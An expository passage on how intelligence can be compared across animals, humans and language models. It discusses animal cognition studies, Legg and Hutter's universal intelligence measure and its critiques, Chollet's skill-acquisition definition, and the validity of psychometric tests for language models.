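Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results support the second hypothesis. But although children and chimpanzees had identical averages in the physical tasks, their scores on individual tasks differed greatly. Children were better at three of the four tasks about causes, and chimpanzees were much better at the stick task. Herrmann and colleagues therefore conceded that the special human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

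The test conditions also favored the children. People designed and administered the battery, so a chimpanzee had to learn from a member of another species, while a child learned from a member of her own and had a parent in the room. Herrmann and colleagues reply that using a human partner had made no significant difference in earlier studies of these social tasks, and that the children were shyer than the apes. This makes nervousness an unlikely explanation for the difference in results, but it doesn't rule out upbringing, since the children had spent two and a half years among people who point at things and show them how things work.

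The gap between 86% and 10% is still too large to dismiss. It shows a difference in what young children and sanctuary chimpanzees do after a demonstration, but we can't conclude from it which of them is more intelligent overall. Comparing overall intelligence is even harder with dogs, which do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones.

### Whether animals have a general factor

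Researchers also ask whether animals that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviewed the evidence and found it most consistent for mice. In a typical set of tests, mice learn to fear a signal, find their way through a maze, tell odours apart and navigate in water. A general factor usually accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation in their scores, compared with about 40% in people. In one experiment, mice that scored higher on this factor were also better at working out the meaning of a new item by exclusion.

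Whether chimpanzees show a general factor depends on the analysis. When Herrmann and colleagues reanalysed their data, they found two factors in the chimpanzees and three in the children, but no general factor in either. Another group gave 99 chimpanzees 13 of the same tasks and did find one. Burkart and colleagues explain that this general factor also seems to disappear after rotation, a technique that makes separate groups of tests stand out more clearly.

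Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of tests. The average correlation was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they consider rather weak support for general intelligence in animals. At that level, scores on one test account for about 3% of the variation in scores on another.

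This seems to conflict with the 30% to 40% for mice, but a little arithmetic shows that it need not. If an animal takes k tests, and every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the share of the variation that falls to the first factor in the most common kind of analysis is

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With six tests and a correlation of 0.185 between them, the first factor's share of the variation is (1 + 5 × 0.185) / 6, or about 32%. Even with no correlation it would be 17%, and chance alone can make it considerably larger in a small sample. For example, *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits*, a study of pheasants, reports a first factor that accounted for 35% of the variation in four tests, even though two of the six correlations between the tests were negative. One of the bowerbird studies in the review by Burkart and colleagues reports 44%, but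 it tested only 11 birds.

The low average correlation of 0.185 could also underestimate how closely the abilities are related, because an animal may be tired, distracted or lucky on the day of a test. If the scores from repeating each test had a correlation of only 0.5 with the first scores, two abilities with a true correlation of 0.37 would show one of about 0.185. So neither the mouse studies nor this average settles how general animal abilities are.

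Even if more careful studies confirmed a general factor, its cause would still be uncertain. It might be health or calmness rather than anything we would call intelligence, although one experiment on 43 mice found that fear, activity and physical fitness did not explain it. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a proposal that animals' scores depend more on associative learning, while people more often use rules. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction that implies nothing about how a mind works. As with g in people, even a strong factor would not show how intelligent mice are.

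### Macphail's hypothesis

The difficulty of comparing species led the psychologist Euan Macphail to propose that all vertebrates except humans are equally intelligent. He based this hypothesis, published in *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), on a review of experiments on fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. It implies that a goldfish is as intelligent as a chimpanzee. He thought humans were an exception because of language.

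Macphail didn't deny that chimpanzees do better than goldfish on many tests, but he argued that an animal can fail a test because of what he called contextual variables, such as poor eyesight, lack of interest in the reward or a body unsuited to the task. In an example described by the NZ Herald, researchers gave elephants a stick and put food just out of reach, and the elephants didn't use the stick. It later emerged that an elephant can't smell properly while holding a stick in its trunk, and elephants rely on smell to find food. In 2011, Preston Foerder and colleagues reported that a young elephant called Kandula had rolled a large plastic cube under hanging fruit and stood on it to reach the fruit.

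Some findings on fish also fit the hypothesis. According to Aellen and colleagues, fish can match primates at counting tasks and at waiting for a better reward, although their brains are on average ten times smaller relative to body size than those of mammals and birds.

Critics replied that nobody can rule out every contextual variable, so no failure could refute Macphail. He could answer that researchers can vary hunger, rewards and equipment one at a time, and that any difference that remained would count against him. A better reply to Macphail uses many tests at once. Burkart and colleagues describe an analysis of 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of test, in which a single factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings. If each experiment's failures had a different accidental cause, the same species should not keep coming out ahead.

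But some contextual variables could affect every test in the same direction. Great apes have better hands than lemurs, for example, and may be calmer around people. The analysis also covered only primates, so it provides no evidence about goldfish. Macphail was right that a failure is poor evidence of inability. His positive claim goes well beyond this, because failing to prove a difference between two species doesn't show that they are equal.

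### Ants, slime moulds, plants and octopuses

For some organisms, people know the facts well and still disagree about the word. Desert ants search for food on nearly featureless ground, along a winding path, and then run straight home. They do this by path integration. The ant keeps a running total of how far it has gone and in which direction. If d<sub>1</sub>, d<sub>2</sub> and so on are the stages of the outward trip, each with a length and a direction, the way home is

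h = −(d<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>2</sub> + … + d<sub>n</sub>)

An ant that has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north from its nest must go 50 metres roughly south-west to get back. If a researcher picks it up and puts it down elsewhere, it runs the same distance in the same direction and searches for the nest there. Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues showed in 2006 that the ants measure distance by something like counting steps. They let ants walk 10 metres to food, then glued stilts to some ants' legs and shortened the legs of others. On the way back, the ants on stilts searched for the nest after about 15 metres and the ants with shortened legs after less than 6.

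Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, use desert ants to contrast two views. Realists think that intelligence is one capacity that systems have to different degrees, so the ant and a human navigator are solving the same problem in different ways. Pluralists think that ants and people have different problems, and that there is no common standard for judging their solutions. Both sides can accept the findings about the stilts. But Oldenburg and colleagues warn that if pluralists count every strategy that suits its environment as intelligent, nearly every surviving species qualifies and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

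Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, consider pigeons, which can find their way home from more than 100 kilometres away. They would not call an individual pigeon intelligent for this, because nearly all pigeons can do it, just as nearly all people learn to walk. They attribute intelligence to the species instead. The fact that nearly all pigeons share the ability is a good reason not to call one more intelligent than another, but a poor reason to deny that they have any intelligence. Nearly all children learn a language, and we don't conclude from this that they lack intelligence.

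Inflexibility is a better reason not to call an animal intelligent. Burkart and colleagues describe digging wasps that have to start over if anyone interrupts them while they prepare a hole for a larva. But the wasps may be more flexible than this suggests. Fred Keijzer (2013) traced a well-known version of the story to the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who had also seen wasps give up the routine after two or three interruptions. An ant also seems inflexible when it sets off in the wrong direction after being moved, but a person who didn't know she had been moved would do the same.

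The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell that can spread over many centimetres. In 2000, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let one fill a maze and put food at two openings. It withdrew from the dead ends and left one thick tube along the shortest route. As fluid flows back and forth through the organism, tubes that carry more of it grow thicker and those that carry less shrink, so the shortest connection tends to survive even though no part of the organism has a map of the maze.

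A Venus flytrap seems to count touches. One touch on its trigger hairs doesn't close the trap, but a second within about half a minute does. Each touch raises the calcium level in the leaf, which then slowly falls, and two touches close together push it over a threshold. The biologist Anthony Trewavas (2003) calls plants intelligent because individual plants vary their behaviour in ways that help them. In 2007, 36 plant scientists signed a letter against the new field of "plant neurobiology", pointing out that nobody had found neurons, synapses or a brain in a plant. Trewavas could accept this and still call plants intelligent, because he doesn't think intelligence requires neurons.

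In *What is intelligent life?*, Desmond and Haslam say that we call behaviour intelligent when it surprises us and stop once we can explain it. This probably describes how many people react to the slime mould. As a rule for using the word, it would oddly imply that humans will stop being intelligent once neuroscientists have fully explained the brain. If the flow of fluid through tubes explains the slime mould's behaviour, that may be a reason to deny that the mould is intelligent, but only because of the kind of explanation it is, not because we have an explanation at all.

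Desmond and Haslam also mention Otto, an octopus that shorted out the bright lights near his tank by squirting water at them. The facts are uncertain here because Otto may not have intended to put out the lights. Other octopuses have learned to open jars and navigate mazes under better controlled conditions, and few biologists hesitate to call them intelligent. It is less clear what the word applies to. About two thirds of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm can still grasp things. Some people therefore locate part of the octopus's intelligence in its arms, while others attribute it only to the whole animal.

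### Anthropofabulation

Even people who agree about an animal's abilities may compare them with an idealised picture of how humans think. The philosopher Cameron Buckner named this mistake "anthropofabulation" in 2013, combining anthropocentrism, which takes humans as the standard, with confabulation, which is making up a story without realising it. People who make it assume, without checking, that humans solve a problem by careful reasoning. When they find that an animal solves it more simply, they conclude that the animal lacks the human ability.

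In 2005 Francisco Silva and colleagues gave adult humans problems similar to the tube with the harmless trap, and the adults also tended to avoid traps that could no longer catch anything. They presumably understood that things don't fall upwards, so the capuchin's avoidance of the trap doesn't show that it lacks this understanding.

Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* describes a related bias in the choice of tests. Many tests depend on human strengths such as hand-eye coordination, which can make an animal fail. Even when an animal succeeds, anthropofabulation can lead us to dismiss its success by saying it "only" used association or followed a cue, although people do both all the time.

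Correcting the mistake doesn't automatically raise our opinion of animals. If people and monkeys both solve a task by habit, the task is not good evidence of understanding in either. Evidence that people understand must then come from elsewhere, such as their ability to explain why the trap is harmless. Buckner's argument helps make the comparison fair, but researchers still have to do the comparison.

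### Several kinds of similarity

People judge whether animals are intelligent by their similarity to humans. Animals can resemble us in what they achieve, in how they achieve it, or in their ancestry and bodies. Chimpanzees largely resemble us in all three ways. They make tools, learn from experience, and have ancestors that separated from ours only about six million years ago.

Other species can resemble humans in one way without resembling them in another. Pothos and Widdows report that crows and their relatives appear to solve problems about as well as chimpanzees do, although the ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago. A desert ant does the same sum as a sailor who estimates her position from speed and compass bearings, but only the sailor had to learn how. The slime mould finds a short route, as a person with a map would, but resembles that person in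 hardly any other way. A newborn baby has human ancestors and a human brain but can solve almost none of these problems.

Someone who goes mainly by ancestry will call apes intelligent but be unsure about crows. Someone who goes by achievements will include crows and may find it hard to exclude slime moulds. Someone who goes mainly by learning will include crows and octopuses but find ants a borderline case, because desert ants learn landmarks but their ability to add up their steps isn't learned. All three people learned the word from human examples, which can't settle the disagreement because humans have all of these features.

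## Definitions of intelligence that do not mention humans

We can't tell from human examples which human features matter for intelligence, so some researchers have tried to define intelligence without mentioning humans. Such a definition would let us apply the same standard to an ant, a person and a language model, much as we can now measure the metal bar that once defined the metre.

### Universal intelligence

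The best-known definition of this kind is in *Universal Intelligence*, by the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007). After comparing definitions by psychologists and others, they define intelligence as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turn this definition into a formula.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The reward stands in for a goal that can't be explained in words, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog. Suppose somebody tosses two coins repeatedly, and the agent wins them whenever it correctly guesses the number of heads. The agent does best by always guessing one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its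 guess.

An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of play. The rule could belong to a program or to a person pressing keys, and the formula doesn't depend on how it works inside. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of them. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the agent's expected total reward in μ. We multiply this reward by the environment's weight, 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, and Σ means that we add up the results for all the environments.

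The weight depends on K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 11 bits long has a weight of 1/2,048.

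The environments need unequal weights because infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests often ask how a series such as 2, 4, 6, 8 continues. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, and it continues with 58. We think 10 is the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the emphasis on performance in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The number series supports it only weakly, since it is evidence only that test writers like simple patterns.

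The sum covers many environments because an intelligent choice can turn out badly in any one of them. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty banknotes and offers them to you one at a time. You soon learn to say "yes" to each, so "yes" is also the intelligent answer to the thirteenth, even if the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who accepts that note. A less intelligent person who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive.

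Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score on this measure, because chess is only one environment and takes a fairly long program to describe. A simple program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it can learn a little in almost any environment. AIXI gets the highest possible score. It is a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the greatest expected reward, given the weights, and no computer could run it.

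Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would score, but they suggest that a person might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the brain specialises in information from the human senses. Their definition therefore allows for the discovery that humans have rather little intelligence, which would be impossible if humans set the standard. Most people would probably doubt the definition if it gave that result.

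Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter reply that the definition of randomness has the same problem and is useful anyway. A sequence can pass every test we have and still contain a pattern nobody has found. A more serious limitation for the question about language models is that every agent has a score, even one that acts at random, and Legg and Hutter don't say how high an agent must score to count as intelligent.

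### Why the weights matter

Suppose there are only two environments. System A scores 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and system B scores 0.5 in both.

| Weights | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.50 |

A is more intelligent with equal weights and B is more intelligent with the other weights, although neither system has changed. A leads only if the first environment has more than three sevenths of the total weight. In Legg and Hutter's formula, A leads if the shortest programs for the two environments are equally long. If the program for the first environment is one bit longer, that environment has half the weight of the second, and B leads.

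The length of a program depends on the language we write it in. Describing chess may take thousands of characters in one language and a single command in another that has chess built in. The formula therefore needs a reference machine, a particular universal computer on which all the programs run. Any such computer can run programs written for any other by using a translating program, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to each description. Those bits hardly affect the length of a very long file, but they can greatly change the weights, because ten more bits make a weight about a thousand times smaller. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the machine can change how agents rank, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple.

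Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later showed how large the effect can be. They describe an environment in which an agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward ever. Some reference machines give this environment 99.9% of the weight. On their scale from 0 to 1, an agent then scores more than 0.999 if it happens to choose the action that leads to heaven and less than 0.001 if it doesn't, whatever else it can do.

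Leike and Hutter also describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen rule, but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. If the reference machine gives this environment enough weight, the chosen rule gets almost the highest possible score. This works for any rule a computer could follow, including "do nothing". A version of AIXI designed for one reference machine can also score close to the minimum when measured with another. They conclude that this measure of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

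Leike and Hutter accept the objection that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to work it out from the length of the programs that machines need to imitate one another, but the calculation had no solution. Allowing only machines that an ordinary machine can imitate with a short program doesn't help either, because we would first have to choose the ordinary machine. The rigged machines are also closer to ordinary ones than one might expect. A machine on which "do nothing" comes within about a thousandth of the top score can run any program for an ordinary machine if about ten bits are added to the program.

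Even given this result, some reference machines are better than others. A measure that ranks doing nothing near the top is plainly a bad measure of intelligence. We know this because we already have some idea of what intelligence is, which we got from people and animals. Legg and Hutter call their definition "in no way anthropocentric", and no human trait appears in the formula, but we would still rely on human judgement to reject the reference machines that give absurd results.

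### Chollet's alternative

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to judging intelligence by performance. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. After practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years, it beat some of the best human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably defeated it. Chollet argues that developers can produce skill at almost any task, either by giving a program unlimited practice or by building the solution into it. If an engineer solves a puzzle from an intelligence test and writes the solution into a program, the program will pass the test because of the engineer's intelligence.

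Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task and a single course of training, his formula comes to

ω × θ × GD / (P + E)

In this formula, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value we place on reaching it. P is priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before training. E is experience, the new and relevant information it receives during training. GD, the generalisation difficulty, measures how much the solution differs from the simplest rule that works in training. The full formula averages the result over the possible courses of training and then over a range of tasks.

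Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.5. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the first system and 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the second, so by this measure the first is twice as intelligent on this task.

Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar part of the formula. Chollet illustrates it with a program that has to label points on a line. In training, the program learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero". The program then has to label −0.1, for which the correct answer is "true". The shortest rule gets this wrong, but a program that had stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. To handle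 new cases, a program may therefore need to keep more information from training than the simplest rule requires.

If the simplest rule that fits the training examples also works on later ones, the generalisation difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's intelligence. Chollet therefore disagrees with Legg and Hutter, who use continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 as their example of intelligent reasoning. Under his formula, it would add nothing if "add two" is the shortest rule that fits. Chollet concedes that this may seem counterintuitive.

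His definition also affects what we could call intelligent in a language model. In his terms, a procedure that trains networks to play games is an intelligent system, whereas a finished network is only a "skill program", the output of that system. By that reasoning, the fixed weights of a language model are an output too. But a model can learn a new kind of puzzle from a few examples during a conversation, so we could treat the running conversation as the learner and the weights as its priors. Everything relevant that the model learned from trillions of words would then increase P and lower its score. It could solve every puzzle it meets and still score low if it began with most of the answers.

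It is debatable whether such a head start should lower our estimate of a system's intelligence. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Their example concerns computing resources, while Chollet's formula counts only information. Still, a surgeon who handles an unexpected complication brilliantly seems intelligent even if she needed twenty years of practice first. Drexler's *Why intelligence isn't a thing* distinguished the ability to learn from the ability to act, and Chollet's definition covers mainly the first. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) similarly argues that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but that the "sprawling intuitive notion" probably doesn't reduce to it. Chollet could accept this, since he doesn't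 claim to have found the one true definition and wants mainly to give AI researchers a useful target.

### How humans return

No species appears in Chollet's formula, but someone has to choose the tasks and assign each a value ω, which Chollet calls subjective. To measure human-like intelligence, he would give high values to tasks that matter to people and zero to tasks that don't.

Humans also determine the priors. Chollet thinks a fair comparison requires systems that start with similar knowledge, because measuring all of a system's knowledge exactly would be impractical. He takes his list of priors from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what babies know from birth. According to this theory, babies expect objects to hold together and not to vanish, expect some of the things around them to pursue goals, and have a basic sense of small numbers and of space. A test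 based on these priors shouldn't use words, or even arrows, because people have to learn what they mean.

Chollet writes that a human frame of reference "is not only legitimate, it is necessary". His main argument starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. A method can therefore be better only for some selection of problems. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, and our bodies can do much that our ancestors never needed to do, but no human body can function on the surface of Venus. Human thinking also suits some problems better than others. Given a small number of points on a map, people are good at finding the shortest route through all of them but very bad at finding the longest.

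The theorem shows that we need some selection of problems, but not that it has to be the human one. We could instead choose the problems that matter to crows, and give the test-takers the priors of a newly hatched crow. Chollet chooses human tasks because he thinks they are the only range of tasks we can meaningfully assess at present, though he accepts that very different kinds of intelligence could exist. So if a language model learns human tasks less efficiently than people do, we can't conclude that it would learn less efficiently on every kind of task, especially if it lacks the priors that babies have.

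### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But they deny that we can add up a system's successes into one meaningful number. If one model of general intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, they say, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different score. The two sets of weights for systems A and B are a simple example.

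They also doubt that the abilities we would be adding belong together. Recognising objects in a cluttered room and grasping them with five fingers both require complicated processing, but it isn't obvious that these skills and solving verbal puzzles are parts of a single ability. Leaving out recognition and grasping would exclude much of what people and animals do with their brains. Taking humans as the standard doesn't solve the problem, because we would have to explain why the standard shouldn't be apes, which presumably also have general intelligence despite being poor at verbal tasks such as spelling.

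They distinguish familiar from strange intelligence instead of using a scale. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, either outwardly, in what the system does, or inwardly, in how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. A language model may be outwardly familiar because it writes as we do, but inwardly it is stranger than either animal, since it did not evolve and doesn't need to find food or a mate. A strange system could be more or less capable than a familiar one, because "strange" describes how the system relates to us, not how intelligent it is.

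Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people notice nothing, yet an image-recognition program misidentifies what it shows. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. They also cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), which suggest that the programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. If abilities are largely separate, a mistake that no human would make shows only a weakness in one area, whereas on a single scale it might seem to place the program far below us. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel include breadth in their definition of general intelligence, so weaknesses in enough areas would still count against a system.

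Tim Crane opposes scales more radically. In the interview with Arnold, he says no scale could rank people, machines and animals from David Chalmers at the top to a bacterium at the bottom. He treats "intelligent" as a term of evaluation whose use depends on context, so he thinks intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover. Someone poor at mathematics may have a sharp sense of how other people feel, and Crane sees no deep psychological fact that makes this count as emotional intelligence. He also concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

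An evaluative word can still allow comparisons. One person can be a better cook than another, even though "good cook" is an evaluation and good cooking has no hidden nature. Crane's rejection of superintelligence doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, on which a superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". We would recognise such a system by comparing it with people in each domain, without having to combine the results into a single score.

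### Rankings that don't depend on the weights

The weights affect how two systems rank only when each outscores the other in some environment. Suppose a third system, C, scores 0.95 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. It beats A and B in both, so it ranks above them under any positive weights. We can't rank A against B until we agree on the weights. Without weights, the scores give only a partial order, which ranks some pairs of systems and leaves others unranked.

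A partial order may be enough for many ordinary comparisons. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If so, we can say that a person has more general intelligence than Deep Blue without knowing the correct weights, or even believing that any exist.

But a result in Leike and Hutter's paper limits this reply. Across all the environments a computer could simulate, no agent does at least as well as another in every one and better in some. For any agent, we can describe an environment that gives it the maximum reward forever for acting as it does, and gives a particular rival nothing for acting differently. System C would no longer rank above B in the partial order if we added an environment that rewarded only behaving like B.

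So "better everywhere" has to mean better in every environment in some limited set. Few people would object to leaving out an environment designed only to reward one agent's habits. It is harder to decide whether to include controlling a body, where people have an obvious advantage over a language model, or recalling facts from millions of documents, where they don't. If people and a model each do better on something in the set, the partial order leaves them unranked. Even when one system ranks above another, the ranking doesn't show whether the lower one is intelligent.

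### Realism and pluralism

Oldenburg and colleagues think these disputes reflect the two views they illustrate with desert ants, realism and pluralism. Realists treat intelligence as one capacity, and believe scientists can discover the process behind it and rank systems by how closely they approach it. Oldenburg and colleagues' main examples of realists include Legg and Hutter. Pluralists believe we can understand each kind of intelligence only in the surroundings where it developed, and that comparing the intelligence of very different systems is impossible or meaningless.

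The best way to solve a problem depends on the surroundings, which is a difficulty for realists. The desert ant's method of finding its nest works well on open ground but would fail in a forest full of obstacles, where landmarks are more useful. If no method is best everywhere, intelligence is not universal in the way realists claim. Realists can answer that the ant and a human navigator are still solving the same abstract problem, path planning, but pluralists reply that "path planning" is only our description of what the ant does.

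Legg and Hutter can also answer that their formula doesn't require one method to be best in each environment. It scores agents on their performance across all environments, and the ant's method could be excellent in the desert and poor overall. But an overall score requires weighting the environments, and Leike and Hutter showed how much the weights depend on the choice of reference machine. The realist no longer has to explain the ant, but now has to justify the weights.

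Pluralism has the opposite difficulty, since it may count every well-adapted organism as intelligent. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that other questions would then be more useful, such as how dangerous a system is to others or how efficient it is in its surroundings. A pluralist could avoid the difficulty by requiring an organism to learn or adapt during its lifetime, but this would be a standard for all species, which pluralists say we can't have.

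The two views also lead to different interpretations of a language model's behaviour. When a model adds two numbers correctly, a realist tends to say that it does arithmetic, as people do, perhaps by another method. A pluralist may ask whether it is doing arithmetic at all, or something else that produces the same answers. Giving the model more sums of the same kind won't settle this, because both expect it to get most of them right.

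Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers fall between the two views. A researcher might believe in a single underlying process but test each ability separately because no universal test is practical yet. They also point out that their "realism" combines two claims, that intelligence is real and that it is one thing, and a person could accept the first without the second. Chollet is hard to place because Oldenburg and colleagues treat his ARC tests as a realist project, but he calls universal intelligence a "conceptually unsound" goal for AI research. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply one definition to every system, as a realist would, but reject the ranking.

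This middle ground seems easier to defend than either extreme. It lets us say that a person and a language model are both trying to plan a delivery route, and that one does it better, without claiming that the better planner is more intelligent overall. It also excludes organisms that succeed without using information to pursue goals, though people may disagree about which organisms those are. But a claim about how intelligent a system is remains incomplete until we specify the goals and environments.

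## Whether tests made for people measure the same thing in language models

Researchers often use tests written for people to compare language models with humans. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, compared the model's results on university and law school admission tests with the spread of human scores. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) liken this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a robot has no pulse. The comparison is a little unfair, because we know that robots have no pulse and we don't know that language models have no intelligence. But even if a model is intelligent, a test that measures intelligence in people might measure something else in the model.

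### What a vocabulary test measures

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, when they compared people of different ages or from different countries. A test has measurement invariance if two test-takers with the same amount of a trait have the same chance of getting any given score, whatever groups they belong to:

P(X = x | θ, g) = P(X = x | θ)

Here X is the score, θ is the amount of the trait and g is the group. If the equation fails, equal scores from two groups may reflect different amounts of the trait.

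Many intelligence tests ask people what words mean. Although knowing what "obdurate" means takes only memory, vocabulary can be used to measure reasoning because people work out the meanings of most words from books and conversation. Someone who is good at this needs to see or hear a word fewer times to learn it, so she will probably know more words than a classmate who has read the same books.

Suppose a pupil has a chance p of learning a word each time she meets it. After n encounters, the chance that she knows it is

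1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

On a test of 40 rare words, two pupils who have met each word five times can expect to know about 33 words if p is 0.3 and 16 if p is 0.1. The test ranks these two correctly. A third pupil also has a p of 0.3, but she moved to the country recently and has met each word only once. She can expect to know 12 words, so the test places her below a classmate who is much worse at working out meanings.

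A language model sees words far more often than a pupil does. If it met each word 10,000 times during training, it would almost certainly know all 40 even if its p were only 0.001, a hundred times lower than the weaker pupil's. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a large vocabulary is poor evidence of whether a test-taker that has read trillions of words is good or bad at working out meanings.

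A fairer test would use made-up words. The researcher could use each word in three sentences and ask what it means, so that the pupils and the model had all seen it three times. A good score would be some evidence that the model can infer meanings from a few examples, at least within a conversation.

### Whether the questions work the same way

Nobody can observe a trait directly, so researchers check for invariance by studying how answers vary. They can use Spearman's formula for g and add a starting level, α<sub>i</sub>:

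X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>θ + ε<sub>i</sub>

Here X<sub>i</sub> is the answer to question i, ε<sub>i</sub> is the part specific to that question, and the loading λ<sub>i</sub> is the weight of the trait in the answer. If the loadings or starting levels differ between people and language models, the test is not invariant.

Sühr and colleagues give the example of a question from a personality questionnaire that is supposed to measure open-mindedness. It asks how far you agree that you are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the question's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, which means that the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in the answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25, and the trait accounted for about 6%.

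One weakness of this comparison is that the 470 people differed in personality, whereas the hundred sets of answers came from one model and differed only because of random choices between tokens. If one woman filled in the questionnaire a hundred times, her open-mindedness would hardly change, and her answers might not show the usual pattern either. Sühr and colleagues admit that treating a single model as a population is disputable.

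Other evidence against these questionnaires avoids this weakness. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study in which three models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. Their answers still scored well on a common measure of internal consistency, so a researcher who checked only that measure would have missed the problem. Averages can also mislead. Suppose a model answers "agree a little", worth 4 points out of 5, to every statement. Half the statements are reversed, so those answers count as 2, and the model's average is 3. The human averages in one sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would appear to have a fairly ordinary personality.

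Researchers can also check whether test scores predict behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality, and compared the scores with what the models did in realistic tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and in some cases the correlation was negative. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr and others, 2023) concludes that either language models lack the trait the tests measure in humans, or the tests measure something different in the models.

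Intelligence tests are less vulnerable to this criticism, because they don't ask test-takers to describe themselves. We can check whether a model has solved an equation without trusting what it says about itself, such as that it is inventive. It is less clear what else we can infer from the solution. When a law graduate passes the bar exam, we expect her to have untested abilities too, such as telling a real court case from an imaginary one. GPT-4 also passed the exam, according to one well-known study. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

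### The general factor in language models

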